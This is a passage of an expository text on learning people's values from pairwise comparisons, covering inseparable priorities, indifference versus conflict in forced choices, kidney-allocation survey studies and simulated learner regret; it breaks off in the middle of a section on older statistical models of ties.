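The learner picks aa, which gives the sister both goods, although the person cares nine times as much about sharing as about family. If the weight on family is ε, the learner's regret is 1 − 3ε/2, and the regret of the worst possible rule is 1 − ε/2. At ε = 0.01, these are 0.985 and 0.995. The more the person cares about sharing, the closer the learner's regret is to that of the worst possible rule.

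Someone with no leaning towards family would do better. Their answers would be random, and a learner with no reason to favour either recipient might pick any of the four rules. Two of the four are best, so the average regret would be 0.5. A slight leaning towards the sister does more harm than none because it is the only thing the learner can detect.

Extra answers make the problem worse. If β is 10, the person picks the sister 62% of the time. A learner that asks about each good once and follows the answers splits the goods 47% of the time by chance, and its average regret is 0.46. With unlimited answers it always picks aa, and the regret rises to 0.85.

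Erasing a priority can also be harmless. If the weight on sharing fairly is below one third, aa is the best rule anyway.

### When the learner misreads a priority

Proportionality with a target of 60% for a is inseparable but not perfectly inseparable, and the learner makes a different mistake with it. The gap in favour of a is +0.70 under half of the background rules and −0.30 under the other half, so it averages +0.20. Someone who cares only about this target will therefore lean towards a for both the first good and the second.

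A score model fits these answers perfectly, with a higher score for a in both cases. The table compares each rule's true value with its value under the learned scores, using the scale and starting point that bring the two as close as possible.

| Rule | True value | Value according to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| aa | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| ab or ba | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| bb | −0.72 | −0.47 |

The learner picks aa, which gives everything to a, although the person wanted a to have only slightly more than half. The regret is 0.30. The regret grows as the target gets closer to half. With a target of 51%, the learner still picks aa, and the regret is 0.48. With a target of exactly 50%, the priority is perfectly inseparable, and each answer is equally likely to go either way.

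This example needs one more condition on the aggregator. If a list of gaps is exactly balanced, adding the same positive amount to each gap must make the result positive. The average and the largest gap meet this condition, but the smallest gap doesn't. A cautious person who uses the smallest gap gets −0.30 for a and −0.70 for b. Both count as 0, so the person tosses a coin.

Flanigan and Si call this problem misinterpretation, because the answers do carry information about proportionality. Suppose the person also wants to keep a promise to give a the first good, and this priority is worth 1 if a gets it and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.8 on proportionality and 0.2 on the promise, and averages over background rules, the gaps in favour of a are

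first good: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

second good: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16

The first gap is 2.25 times the second. With equal weights, the gaps would be 0.6 and 0.1, a ratio of 6. An unknown β multiplies both gaps and doesn't change their ratio, so a learner that knew what the two priorities were could recover the weights and would choose ab, the best rule. A learner that fits scores to the same answers scores a above b in both cases and picks aa, with a regret of 0.24. If the target had been exactly 50%, the gap for the second good would be 0 whatever the weights, and knowing the priorities would not help.

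The learner has to get that knowledge from outside the comparisons, because someone who wants *a* to have as much as possible could give exactly the same answers as someone who cares only about the 60% target.

### Cycles and poor fit

The aggregator determines whether a misread priority shows up as a bad fit. If people take averages, a score model always fits, whatever their priorities. The average gap between y and y′ is the average value of all the rules with y in this case, minus the average value of the same rules with y′ instead, and those two averages can serve as scores. So when people take averages, a good fit is no evidence that their priorities are separable.

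Other aggregators can produce answers that no score model fits. Suppose a, b and c share a van in weekly turns, and the person wants the turns to rotate in that order. Giving the van to the next in line is worth 1, to the one after that 0.5, and to last week's user again 0. The two cases are last week and this week, and the researcher asks only about this week.

| Last week's user | Gap for a over b | Gap for b over c | Gap for c over a |
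|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| b | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| c | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Median | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Someone who goes by the median prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. With β at 4, they make each of these choices 88% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two percentages imply that the person will pick a over c 98% of the time, but they do so only 12% of the time. If the researcher asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair, however many answers the learner collects. Yet the person isn't confused, and would rank the three without hesitation if told who had the van last week.

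Flanigan and Si suggest that inseparable priorities may be one source of the inconsistency researchers find in people's answers. But as with the snack choices, a poor fit alone doesn't show the cause.

### How much depends on symmetry

The gaps can cancel exactly even without perfect inseparability. The proof requires only a slightly weaker condition, that reversing the sign of every gap leaves the same list of gaps. Egalitarianism with three equal goods isn't perfectly inseparable, but it meets this condition, so its gaps cancel. Cancellation can also persist when people disregard rules they find absurd. An egalitarian might refuse to consider aa and bb as backgrounds, but ab and ba still produce equal and opposite gaps.

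Real tasks often lack this balance because the recipients start from different positions. Suppose b already gets a benefit of 0.25 in each case from another source, and the person cares only about equality. Then aa is worth 0.5, ab and ba are worth 1, and bb is worth 0. The gap for giving a good to a is +1 if b gets the other good and −0.5 if a does, for an average of +0.25. Equality now affects the answers, but someone who averages over the other good's two possible recipients leans towards a both times. The learner therefore misreads the priority instead of missing it, and picks aa at a regret of 0.5. Giving both goods to a is the best rule only if b's head start is more than 0.5 in each case, and then the learner is right.

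A slight asymmetry makes little practical difference. If equality scores b 0.01 higher, and the weights are 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family, equality adds 0.009 to a gap of 0.05. At β = 10, this raises the chance of choosing the sister from 62.2% to 64.3%. Even a learner that detected this increase could fit it with a slightly higher β.

### What people may have in mind instead

The condition that order does not matter is harder to defend. Flanigan and Si assume it but do not test it on people. Someone who answers questions for a food bank may know how it works now and judge each case as a change to current practice. The same background rule then affects every answer. With weights of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family, the learner's choice depends on the rule the person has in mind, even when there are enough answers to average out mistakes.

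| Rule the person pictures | First good | Second good | Learned rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | b | b | bb | 0.95 |
| ab | a | b | ab | 0 |
| ba | b | a | ba | 0 |
| bb | a | a | aa | 0.85 |
| All four equally | a | a | aa | 0.85 |

A person who pictures the sister getting everything will give each good to b to make the split more equal. Either change would be an improvement on its own, but the learner makes both, and the sister ends up with nothing. The learner finds a best rule only when the person already had one in mind. However, the answers do now reflect the person's concern for equality. If the learner knew that the person had pictured ab, it could recover the weights from the relative strength of the two answers, which have gaps of +0.95 and −0.85 in favour of a.

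People may also treat their own earlier answers as the background. When asked about the first good, the person leans slightly towards the sister. When asked about the second, they remember that she already has one and choose b. The learner ends up with ab, which is a best rule. If the questions come in the opposite order, it usually ends up with ba, which is just as good. But researchers often randomise question order to keep it from affecting the results. At β = 10, the person would choose the sister 62% of the time for whichever good came first and 38% of the time for the other. If the researchers pool the answers from many such surveys without regard to order, the sister gets each good 50% of the time, as she would if the person chose at random.

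Fourth, the person may ignore everything outside the case. For someone who cares about equality, each of these habits would produce a different pattern in the data.

| How the person treats the other cases | Does question order matter? | Do answers differ where current practice differs? | Do answers change if the person learns what happens in the other cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs all rules equally | No | No | Yes |
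| Pictures current practice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers earlier answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ignores them | No | No | No |

There is some evidence for the third habit. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) reports two survey experiments in which people's answers changed with the order of the questions. Linked preferences, like Ann's in the referendum example, explained these changes, while political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not. People who weighed all backgrounds equally would have given the same answers in either order. But a respondent can easily keep a few political issues in mind, whereas remembering who received the kidneys in the previous 27 questions would be much harder.

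Research on hiring suggests that priorities about a whole group carry less weight when people make one choice at a time. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six preregistered experiments with 3,509 participants. People who had to select a single member of a group were less likely than people who had to select several to choose candidates whose gender would make the group more diverse. This is consistent with isolated questions hiding distributional priorities, but it doesn't show that opposing verdicts cancelled out. In one experiment, differences in how much participants considered the group's diversity explained part of the effect, so some may not have thought about the rest of the group.

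People can be just as selective about fairness. Exley and Kessler, in *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, found that people sometimes apply it to one part of what everyone receives and disregard the total. They did this even when the parts were just tokens worth one cent and two cents, and also in decisions about taxes and workers' pay. Someone who does this might treat each kidney as a separate problem and give it to whichever of the two patients seems worse off. That priority is separable, and a score model can represent it, so the learner loses nothing if it is what the person really values. But the participants in these experiments divided money differently depending on which part the researchers drew their attention to. A person asked about a single case may therefore apply a narrow kind of fairness that they would not endorse after seeing the results of the whole rule.

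## Indifference and conflict behind a forced answer

A forced choice can mislead even when a person can judge everything they care about within a single case. They have to pick one option even if they have no real reason to prefer either, or have strong reasons for both.

### Two totals instead of one gap

The person in Flanigan and Si's model has a separate total of evidence for each option. A score model keeps only the difference between the two totals, but Flanigan and Si also keep their sum:

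valence = evidence for y + evidence for y′

decisiveness = evidence for y − evidence for y′

Valence measures how much reason the person has to care about the choice, and decisiveness measures how far those reasons favour y. Two thresholds, written here as τᵣ and τₖ, sort every question into one of four states.

| State | Valence | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | below τᵣ | any |
| Prefers y | at least τᵣ | at least τₖ × valence |
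| Prefers y′ | at least τᵣ | at most −τₖ × valence |
| In conflict | at least τᵣ | between those two limits |

Suppose a runaway trolley will hit either the person's mother or 1000 strangers. The person gives a weight of 0.5 to protecting family and 0.5 to saving the most people, and each priority favours its side with the maximum strength of 1. Each side then totals 0.5, so valence is 1 and decisiveness is 0. If the trolley will instead hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, neither priority is at stake, so both totals are 0. With both thresholds at 0.25, the person is in conflict in the first case and indifferent in the second. In a score model, the gap between the options is 0 in both cases, so the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either option.

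The sum also matters when the gap isn't zero. The last three rows of this table have the same gap, so a score model with β = 10 predicts the same forced answers for them, but the person is in a different state in each row.

| Evidence for y | Evidence for y′ | Valence | Decisiveness | State | Predicted forced choice of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | In conflict | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | 50% |
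| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | In conflict | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Prefers y | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Indifferent | 88% |

The limit for conflict is a share of valence, so whether the person is conflicted depends on the ratio between the totals. At a limit of 0.25, the person has a preference only if one total is at least five thirds of the other. Totals of 0.3 and 0.1 meet this condition because their ratio is 3, but totals of 0.6 and 0.4 don't because their ratio is only 1.5.

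The model also predicts what people would say if they could report any of the four states. When valence is above its threshold, the probability of answering "y" is the link function applied to β × (decisiveness − τₖ × valence). With totals of 0.6 and 0.4, the person answers "y" 38% of the time, "y′" 1% of the time and "I'm torn" 61% of the time. With totals of 0.3 and 0.1, the figures are 73%, 5% and 22%. With totals of 0.2 and 0, the person always reports indifference, because Flanigan and Si add no noise at the valence threshold. If both thresholds are zero, nobody is undecided, as score models assume.

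The totals depend on the formula for each priority. If the formula for "save the most people" reflects only which group is larger, a choice between one's mother and two strangers produces the same totals as a choice between one's mother and 1000 strangers. The formula has to count lives to describe someone who would save their mother without hesitation in the first dilemma but agonise over the second.

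People can be torn between whole rules as well as between outputs, and Flanigan and Si define the four states for rules in the same way. In the example with two goods, the rule ab gives one good to the person's sister and one to b, while aa gives her both. If w is the weight on sharing fairly, the evidence for ab is w and the evidence for aa is (1 − w)/2. These are equal when w is one third, where the weighted totals of the two rules also tie. With the same thresholds, anyone whose w is between about 0.23 and 0.45 is in conflict. When w is one third, choosing either rule gives zero regret, but the person would not find the choice easy.

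A single inseparable priority can produce conflict too. The person with a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family leans towards the sister by 0.05. If they combine background rules by taking the largest gap, equality adds 0.9 to both sides, so the totals are 0.95 and 0.9, and the person is torn. If they take averages, equality adds nothing, so the totals are 0.05 and 0, and the person is indifferent. The forced answer would be the same in both cases. Flanigan and Si analyse inseparable priorities and indecision separately, but their definitions imply that a report of conflict could show that a learner has missed something, without showing what it missed.

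### What people do when they don't have to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The 62 people in one group could also answer "flip a coin", while the 60 in the other had to pick a patient. On every question, both groups chose the same patient more often than the other.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
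|---|---|---|---|
| Coin available (930 answers) | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Forced choice (900 answers) | 83% | 17% | – |

If people chose the coin only when they were indifferent, those forced to choose should have split evenly in the same situations. The more popular patient gets 77% of the votes if each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if coin flips are ignored. The forced group chose that patient 83% of the time, which differs significantly from both figures, although the test overstates the certainty by treating each participant's 15 answers as independent. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who chose the coin therefore probably had a leaning that they preferred not to act on.

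On one question, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, while 54 of the 60 people who were forced to choose picked the same patient. A learner trained only on the forced answers would estimate a large score gap from that 90% agreement. McElfresh and colleagues describe how this can happen with two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced, but most preferred to flip a coin if they could. This resembles the last row of the table above, where all the evidence is on one side but there is very little of it.

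A participant may choose a coin toss without being undecided. They may firmly believe that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate a kidney, or they may not want to be responsible for the outcome. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered language models several versions of the third option, including "Both patients deserve the kidney". Offering people the same wordings would help show how many choose the coin because they like lotteries.

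In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues asked 132 people about 40 random pairs each, with the option of flipping a coin. Twenty-six never used the coin. For each of the other 106, the researchers used half of the person's answers to fit models based on different reasons for being undecided, then tested the models on the other half.

| Model | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Undecided when the patients' scores are close | 29 |
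| Undecided when the scores are far apart | 11 |
| Undecided when both scores are low | 8 |
| Undecided when both scores are high | 22 |
| Undecided unless one patient is better on every trait | 0 |
| Standard logistic model | 5 |
| Random answers | 1 |
| Small neural network | 30 |

The neural network reproduced its training answers almost perfectly, but for the typical participant it predicted new answers slightly worse than guessing would. The five indecision models predicted new answers about equally well, and 20 training answers per person are too few to tell which reason for indecision applied to which participant. Still, close scores were the best explanation for only some participants, which is more evidence against treating every coin flip as a tie.

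None of these models quite matches Flanigan and Si's idea of conflict. Suppose two patients are identical and both are excellent candidates. Someone who is undecided when both scores are high will hesitate, because each patient has a strong claim. In Flanigan and Si's model, no priority favours either patient, so valence is 0 and the person is indifferent. The hesitant person and the indifferent person might well both choose the coin, but only the hesitant one would feel bad about turning a patient away.

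Researchers can also ask people directly whether they are torn. Flanigan and Si cite experiments by Rosas and colleagues (2019) on sacrificial dilemmas, where saving some people means harming others. Many participants reported feeling conflicted while making each judgment. Reported conflict is closer to what the theory describes than a coin flip is, but a person can feel conflicted and still know which option they prefer.

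Flanigan and Si also went back to the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, each of which contained three comparisons. They coded the transcripts by hand and separately with a language model, looking for five signs of indecision:

- saying that the choice is hard
- changing one's mind mid-sentence
- weighing both options at length
- hedging before answering
- showing discomfort at having to choose

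Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of their three comparisons. Keswani and colleagues had counted only six participants as uncertain. Much of the difference comes from the criteria, which count a phrase such as "I think maybe" as hedging. Interviewers had also asked participants to explain their reasoning, which encourages them to weigh both options aloud. The 18 therefore probably include people who thought carefully and then reached a clear decision.

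Some remarks point to conflict rather than indifference. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20. They said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

### Whether people repeat their answers

If a forced answer reflects a settled preference, the person should usually give the same answer when asked again. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* with choices about which patient should get a kidney, but each study had fewer than 50 participants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with many more participants in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Their results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed all their attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons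 between patients described by eight traits. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers reordered the traits and sometimes swapped the patients' positions on the screen so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

When a comparison was repeated, participants departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. These figures make the answers look more consistent than they were, because even someone who tossed a coin every time would, over six showings, depart from their own more common answer only about 34% of the time. An average of 20% is more than halfway to that level.

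People were most consistent when seven traits favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less consistent when four traits favoured each patient, or when two favoured each and the other four were equal. They also changed their answers more often when a logistic model fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores.

Score models predict more switching when scores are close, so this pattern is not in itself evidence of conflict. A better test would compare balanced pairs that have two traits on each side with balanced pairs that have four, matched so that the score gaps are equal. A score model would predict the same amount of switching in both, while Flanigan and Si's model would predict more reports of conflict with four traits, because the person has more reasons for each patient. Keswani and colleagues' results can't test this because they chose their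 comparisons by the number of trade-offs and did not offer an "I can't decide" option. The reports of conflict are needed because extra switching could also be explained by Si's idea that some pairs are harder to compare.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and checked how often two of these models agreed on new comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between the sessions grew. If people had fixed preferences and made unrelated mistakes, models from sessions a day apart would agree no more often than models from sessions a week apart. Some participants seem to have changed how they decided, for example by relying on fewer traits in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were bored. For other participants, the changes looked random.

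### Equally good or impossible to rank

Economic theory usually assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, a person considers one at least as good as the other. If they can't rank some pairs this way, their preferences are *incomplete*. Forced choices can't reveal incomplete preferences, because the person must pick an option even when they can't rank the pair. Even a "can't decide" button doesn't distinguish options the person considers equally good from options they can't rank.

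A researcher can separate indifference from conflict by slightly improving one option. Suppose a person cannot choose between patients a and b. The researcher adds a year to the life patient a would gain from the kidney, and the person agrees that this makes patient a's case stronger. If the two cases were exactly equal before, patient a's must now be better. So if the person still can't choose, the two were not exactly equal.

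This works only if "equally good" means exactly equal. In Flanigan and Si's model, indifference covers a range. With the valence threshold at 0.25, totals of 0 and 0 mean indifference, and so do totals of 0.1 and 0. So an improvement worth 0.1 would leave someone with totals of 0 and 0 indifferent, just as it would leave someone with totals of 0.4 and 0.4 in conflict. The test can rule out an exact tie, but it can't distinguish conflict from indifference.

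Another approach is to charge a small amount for not choosing. Someone who considers two options equally good loses nothing by picking either, so they have no reason to pay to postpone the decision. Someone who cannot rank them might pay, but so might someone who hopes to learn more or wants somebody else to take responsibility.

People also put off decisions when none of the options is good enough. McElfresh and colleagues cite this as one of several explanations for indecision from the economist Georgios Gerasimou (2018). A researcher could test for it by improving both options. Someone who was waiting for an acceptable option should then choose, while someone who was torn should stay torn if the reasons on each side are still balanced. Flanigan and Si cite experiments by Tversky and Shafir (1992) and by Dhar (1997) in which conflict made people more likely to postpone a choice, take a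 default or look for other options. These results are hard to explain if hesitation always means that two options are equally good.

### Other explanations for hesitation

The simplest alternative is that people have a complete ranking but make random errors, such as misreading a question or misjudging a close case. McElfresh and colleagues' results partly support this, since people appear to lean towards one patient even when they would rather flip a coin. Random error also explains why people switch more when scores are close, but not why the models from different sessions grow less alike over time or why people say they feel torn. Researchers could test it further by asking for a confidence rating with each repeated answer. If people switch between answers they are sure of, misreading or a real change of mind is more likely than conflict.

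People may also want to save effort. Flanigan and Si note that participants might overuse a coin button, or any other option that lets them avoid deciding. In the kidney interviews, participants often ignored some of the traits to make the decision simpler. But Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when people took longer over them, whereas careless clicking would produce the opposite pattern. Response times could also help identify people who use the coin button to save effort, because they should press it quickly. Another test is to tell participants that they will have to justify their answers. Flanigan and Si cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggesting that people consider trade-offs more fully when they are accountable to others. Accountability should therefore reduce indecision from laziness, but it could increase conflict by making people notice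 more reasons on each side.

The person may even have had no preference until the researcher asked. Psychologists call a preference formed this way *constructed*. Flanigan and Si cite work by Paul Slovic and by Amos Tversky and colleagues that suggests the weight people give to a consideration can change with the form of the question. Bigman and Gray criticize the Moral Machine on similar grounds. Repeating the same question can't test this explanation, because a format that influences people the same way every time would also produce stable answers. Researchers would have to present the same trade-off in several formats, such as a choice, a rating and a question about how many extra years of life would make two patients equal. If the implied weights differ by more than the noise within each format, at least some of the preference comes from the question.

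Flanigan and Si separate a person's priorities from the process that turns them into answers. This is useful if the person has stable priorities and the format distorts how they are expressed. But if the priorities themselves change with the format, a learner has no fixed weights to recover, even if the person can report indecision.

Some people have values they refuse to trade at all, which psychologists call *protected* or *sacred* values. A person who would never sacrifice a family member might press "I can't decide" because they object to the question, even though they know what they would do. In Flanigan and Si's model, other priorities can in principle outweigh any priority, but very unequal weights can imitate a refusal. If the person puts 0.99 on family and 0.01 on saving the most people, the choice between their mother and 1000 strangers gives totals of 0.99 and 0.01, so the model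 counts them as decided. Conflict arises only if something equally important is on the other side, as when they can save only one of two relatives and have a different strong reason for saving each.

Researchers could distinguish a refusal from ordinary conflict by changing the stakes. Someone who is torn between their mother and 1000 strangers may choose a million strangers over her, while a person with a protected value will give the same answer at any number. If two protected values are at stake, no change in the numbers will settle the choice, and this could look like ordinary conflict in a survey that used only one number. Researchers would also need to offer "I don't think anyone should make this trade" as a separate answer from "I'm torn".

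Guzmán and colleagues (2022) argue, more optimistically, that people have a moral trade-off system that weighs conflicting values and picks the option that seems most right overall, and that the resulting judgments are coherent. If so, a person may feel torn and still have a complete ranking of the options. A question with only two options could even create some of the difficulty of choosing, because it often leaves out the compromise the person would prefer.

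This view differs from Flanigan and Si's account only in cases where people say they are torn. To test it, researchers could ask people whether they feel torn, make them choose anyway, and compare the answers given in conflict with answers to easier questions that have the same estimated score gap. If the two sets are equally consistent, and people in conflict still respond sensibly when more lives are at stake on one side, then they had a ranking all along and only felt conflicted. If the answers in conflict are much less consistent, or depend on irrelevant details such as which option comes first, a learner should not treat them as ordinary preferences.

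## What forced answers cost, and what reported indecision adds

A learner that treats every forced answer as an ordinary preference may lose very little or a great deal, depending on how people choose when they are undecided. Flanigan and Si simulated several ways people might make that choice, then let the simulated people say that they couldn't decide.

### The simulated task

In each case, a system has to choose one of five candidates, for example to receive a kidney. Every candidate has five features, each with a random value between 0 and 1. For each feature, the person has a priority to choose candidates with a high value. These priorities are perfectly separable, and the best rule picks the candidate with the highest weighted sum of feature values. The learner has access to the features but not the weights. Each question compares two candidates, and the learner selects it for its expected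 information gain.

Flanigan and Si repeated each test with 40 random sets of true weights, each tending to put most of the weight on one or two features. They set β at 10, so a person who answers with ordinary Bradley-Terry noise picks the better candidate 73% of the time when the gap is 0.1.

They measured three kinds of loss. The *weight error* is the sum of the absolute errors in the five weights, which can't exceed 2. *Average regret* is the value lost by using the learned rule on random cases, as a share of the average gap between the best and worst candidates. *Worst-case regret* is the most the rule could lose in any single case, as a share of the largest gap any case could have.

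### When undecided people have to pick

In the first experiment, both thresholds for indecision are 0.25, so someone who cares about only one feature would be indifferent between the candidates in 44% of random pairs. The simulated people answer with ordinary noise whenever they have a preference. When undecided, some still answer with ordinary noise, while others toss a coin, follow their most important priority, or pick the candidate whose features are most like their own. The learner's model assumes ordinary noise in every answer, and the learner presents pairs until its estimates settle. It recovers the weights almost perfectly for people whose answers fit that assumption.

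| When undecided, the person | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The weight errors for these three habits were between 14% and 24% of the maximum. When people decided difficult cases by their top priority alone, the learner overestimated how much that priority mattered to them. It gave the top feature 0.13 too much weight on average, and too much in 38 of the 40 runs. When people favoured candidates like themselves, in 35 of 40 runs the learner shifted weight towards the features on which those people scored highly. Coin tosses also caused errors, but they didn't consistently shift the weights in either of these directions.

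The average losses look harmless because a rule with the wrong weights still makes the right choice in most cases. Suppose the only two features have true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the learner estimates 0.8 and 0.2. For two candidates with random features, the learned rule picks the wrong one about 5% of the time. These errors occur only when each candidate is ahead on one feature and the two weighted leads nearly balance, so the average regret is about 0.6%.

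A few cases are much worse. Suppose one candidate is 1 higher on the second feature and slightly more than 0.25 lower on the first. This candidate is better by almost 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125 under the true weights, but the learned rule narrowly prefers the other one. The resulting loss is almost 12.5% of the largest possible gap, about twenty times the average loss.

How reassuring the averages are depends on who the candidates are. If a hospital had already removed every patient who was worse than another on both features, each patient in a remaining pair would be ahead on one feature. The learned rule in this example would then be wrong about 10% of the time, and the average regret would triple to 1.8%. People are also most likely to want a carefully designed rule for difficult trade-offs like these.

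Tossing a coin gives lower average regret than following the top priority, but higher worst-case regret. Flanigan and Si explain that a learner misled by the top priority gives too much weight to something the person does care about, so even its mistakes favour candidates who are good in an important respect. Errors from coin tosses have no such connection to the true weights. A preference for candidates like oneself does the most damage, because a person's own features may have little to do with what they value.

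Pure coin tossing doesn't fit the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues, because many people who chose the coin probably leaned towards one patient. The survey is consistent with either ordinary noise or following a top priority. Telling these two apart would require answers from the same people in both formats.

### Letting people say that they can't decide

The second experiment compares learners that each ask 100 questions. The first gets forced answers with ordinary noise, the ideal condition for a standard score model. The others question people who can report being undecided. The second learner drops every undecided answer, though the question still counts towards the 100. The third uses separate reports of indifference and conflict, and the fourth gets a single answer, "undecided", that covers both.

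| Learner | Weight error after 100 questions, thresholds 0.4 | Average regret after 25 questions, thresholds 0.4 | Average regret after 25 questions, thresholds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses indifference and conflict | 0.014 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Gets ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Drops undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% | 5.4% |

The ideal forced answers don't depend on the thresholds, so the difference between 1.2% and 0.8% must be due to chance. The advantage of using indecision is far larger than that difference. With thresholds of 0.4, the learner that used indecision had a weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask one person.

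An undecided answer helps because it limits the weights from two sides. Suppose a person compares two candidates, one who is 1 higher on the first of two features and one who is 1 higher on the second. If the person makes no mistakes, a forced answer shows only whether the weight on the first feature is above or below 0.5. With a conflict threshold of 0.2, "I'm torn" puts that weight between 0.4 and 0.6, which is one fifth of the possible range. A clear preference also becomes more informative, because it now means that the weight is above 0.6 or below 0.4. If every weight was equally likely beforehand, allowing an undecided answer raises the average information from 1 bit to 1.52 bits.

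This alone would not make learning many times faster. Much of the advantage may come from the simulation adding noise to decisive answers and reports of conflict but not to reports of indifference, which follow the valence threshold exactly.

A learner can exploit this with a pair that differs on only one feature. If the difference is 0.8 and the indifference threshold is 0.4, the person reports indifference exactly when the weight on that feature is below 0.5. If they state a preference instead, a second pair that differs by about 0.53 shows whether the weight is above 0.75. Ten such questions would narrow the range of possible weights to about a thousandth of its original width. Forced answers to the same questions would reveal very little, because nearly everyone picks the candidate who is ahead on the only feature that differs. The simulated learner chose from 50 random pairs each time,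 so it couldn't search this precisely, but it could still benefit from error-free reports.

To test how much their results depended on the noise, Flanigan and Si replaced the logistic curve in the learner's model with a flexible curve that the learner had to estimate. This made almost no difference to the learner that used indecision, while the other learners did worse. But the reports of indifference were still free of noise, so the test doesn't show what would happen if people were inconsistent about when they feel indifferent. People probably are inconsistent about this, so the real advantage of using indecision is likely to be smaller.

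A single careless press could also permanently rule out a person's true weights. This happens if they report indifference when valence is above a known threshold, because the learner then gives those weights a probability of zero. The combined "undecided" answer carries less of this risk, because above that threshold it could still be a report of conflict.

A learner that had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights learned almost as quickly as one that knew the thresholds in advance.

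### Why the kind of indecision hardly matters

The learner that received a single "undecided" answer did almost as well as the one that received separate answers for indifference and conflict. A likely reason is that it can often infer the kind of indecision from the candidates' features. If two candidates differ by at least 0.4 on every feature, valence is at least 0.4 whatever the person's weights are, so with an indifference threshold of 0.4, "undecided" must mean conflict. If one candidate is ahead on all five features, no priority supports the other, so "undecided" almost certainly means indifference.

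This depends on the learner accounting for every feature that matters to the participant. If the participant cares about whether a patient has children and the learner doesn't account for that, it may treat two patients as almost identical when the participant is badly torn between them.

The distinction may also be useful for more than speed. As Flanigan and Si point out, indifference shows where a person could easily accept a compromise with other people, and conflict shows where any decision involves a serious sacrifice. If a person's priorities are separable, this applies to whole rules as well. Someone who is torn between two outputs in a case is also torn between two rules that differ only in that case.

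### Why dropping undecided answers goes wrong

Discarding the questions that a person can't answer biases the sample that remains. The person with totals of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, again picks the first option 38% of the time and the second 1% of the time, and is torn the rest of the time. If the learner drops the reports of conflict, the first option wins 97% of the remaining comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model then estimates the gap at about 0.35 when it is really 0.2, and more answers of the same kind will not correct the error.

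Dropping reports of indifference removes evidence about less important features. With an indifference threshold of 0.4, someone who gives a feature a weight of 0.3 is indifferent between any two candidates who differ only on that feature. The learner discards all of these answers, even though they show that the weight is small.

A learner that drops undecided answers may also waste its remaining questions. A dropped answer leaves its estimates unchanged, so the same kind of question still looks informative. In the simulations, most of the answers this learner received were soon undecided. At thresholds of 0.6, its weight error after 100 questions was 0.62, compared with 0.012 for the learner that used indecision.

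### When forced answers do better

Ideal forced answers were better only when people were undecided about almost everything. At a threshold of 0.8, someone who cares about a single feature is undecided on 96% of random pairs, so an "undecided" answer is predictable and gives the learner little information. Forced answers don't have this problem because the simulation assumes that undecided people still respond to small gaps in a perfectly regular way. Flanigan and Si consider that assumption least plausible when people are undecided this often.

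Even with a threshold of 0.4, the same person would be indifferent between the two options in 64% of random pairs, whereas participants in the kidney survey chose the coin in 30% of their answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey used a fixed set of patients and people choose a coin for various reasons.

Real people might also say they are undecided just to save effort. Flanigan and Si add that undecided answers might be less useful in an ordinary survey with random or fixed questions. Their learner chose its questions to get a mix of decisive and undecided answers, but in a random set the undecided answers might be rarer or come from less informative questions. And since all the simulated priorities are separable, the experiment doesn't show whether reports of indecision would help a learner detect a priority such as equality.

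### Two older models of ties

Statisticians worked on a simpler version of this problem decades ago. Rao and Kupper proposed a version of the Bradley-Terry model in 1967 that allows for ties. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and will call a tie if the difference is below some limit. With β at 1, their formula is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(−(V(x,y) − V(x,y′))))

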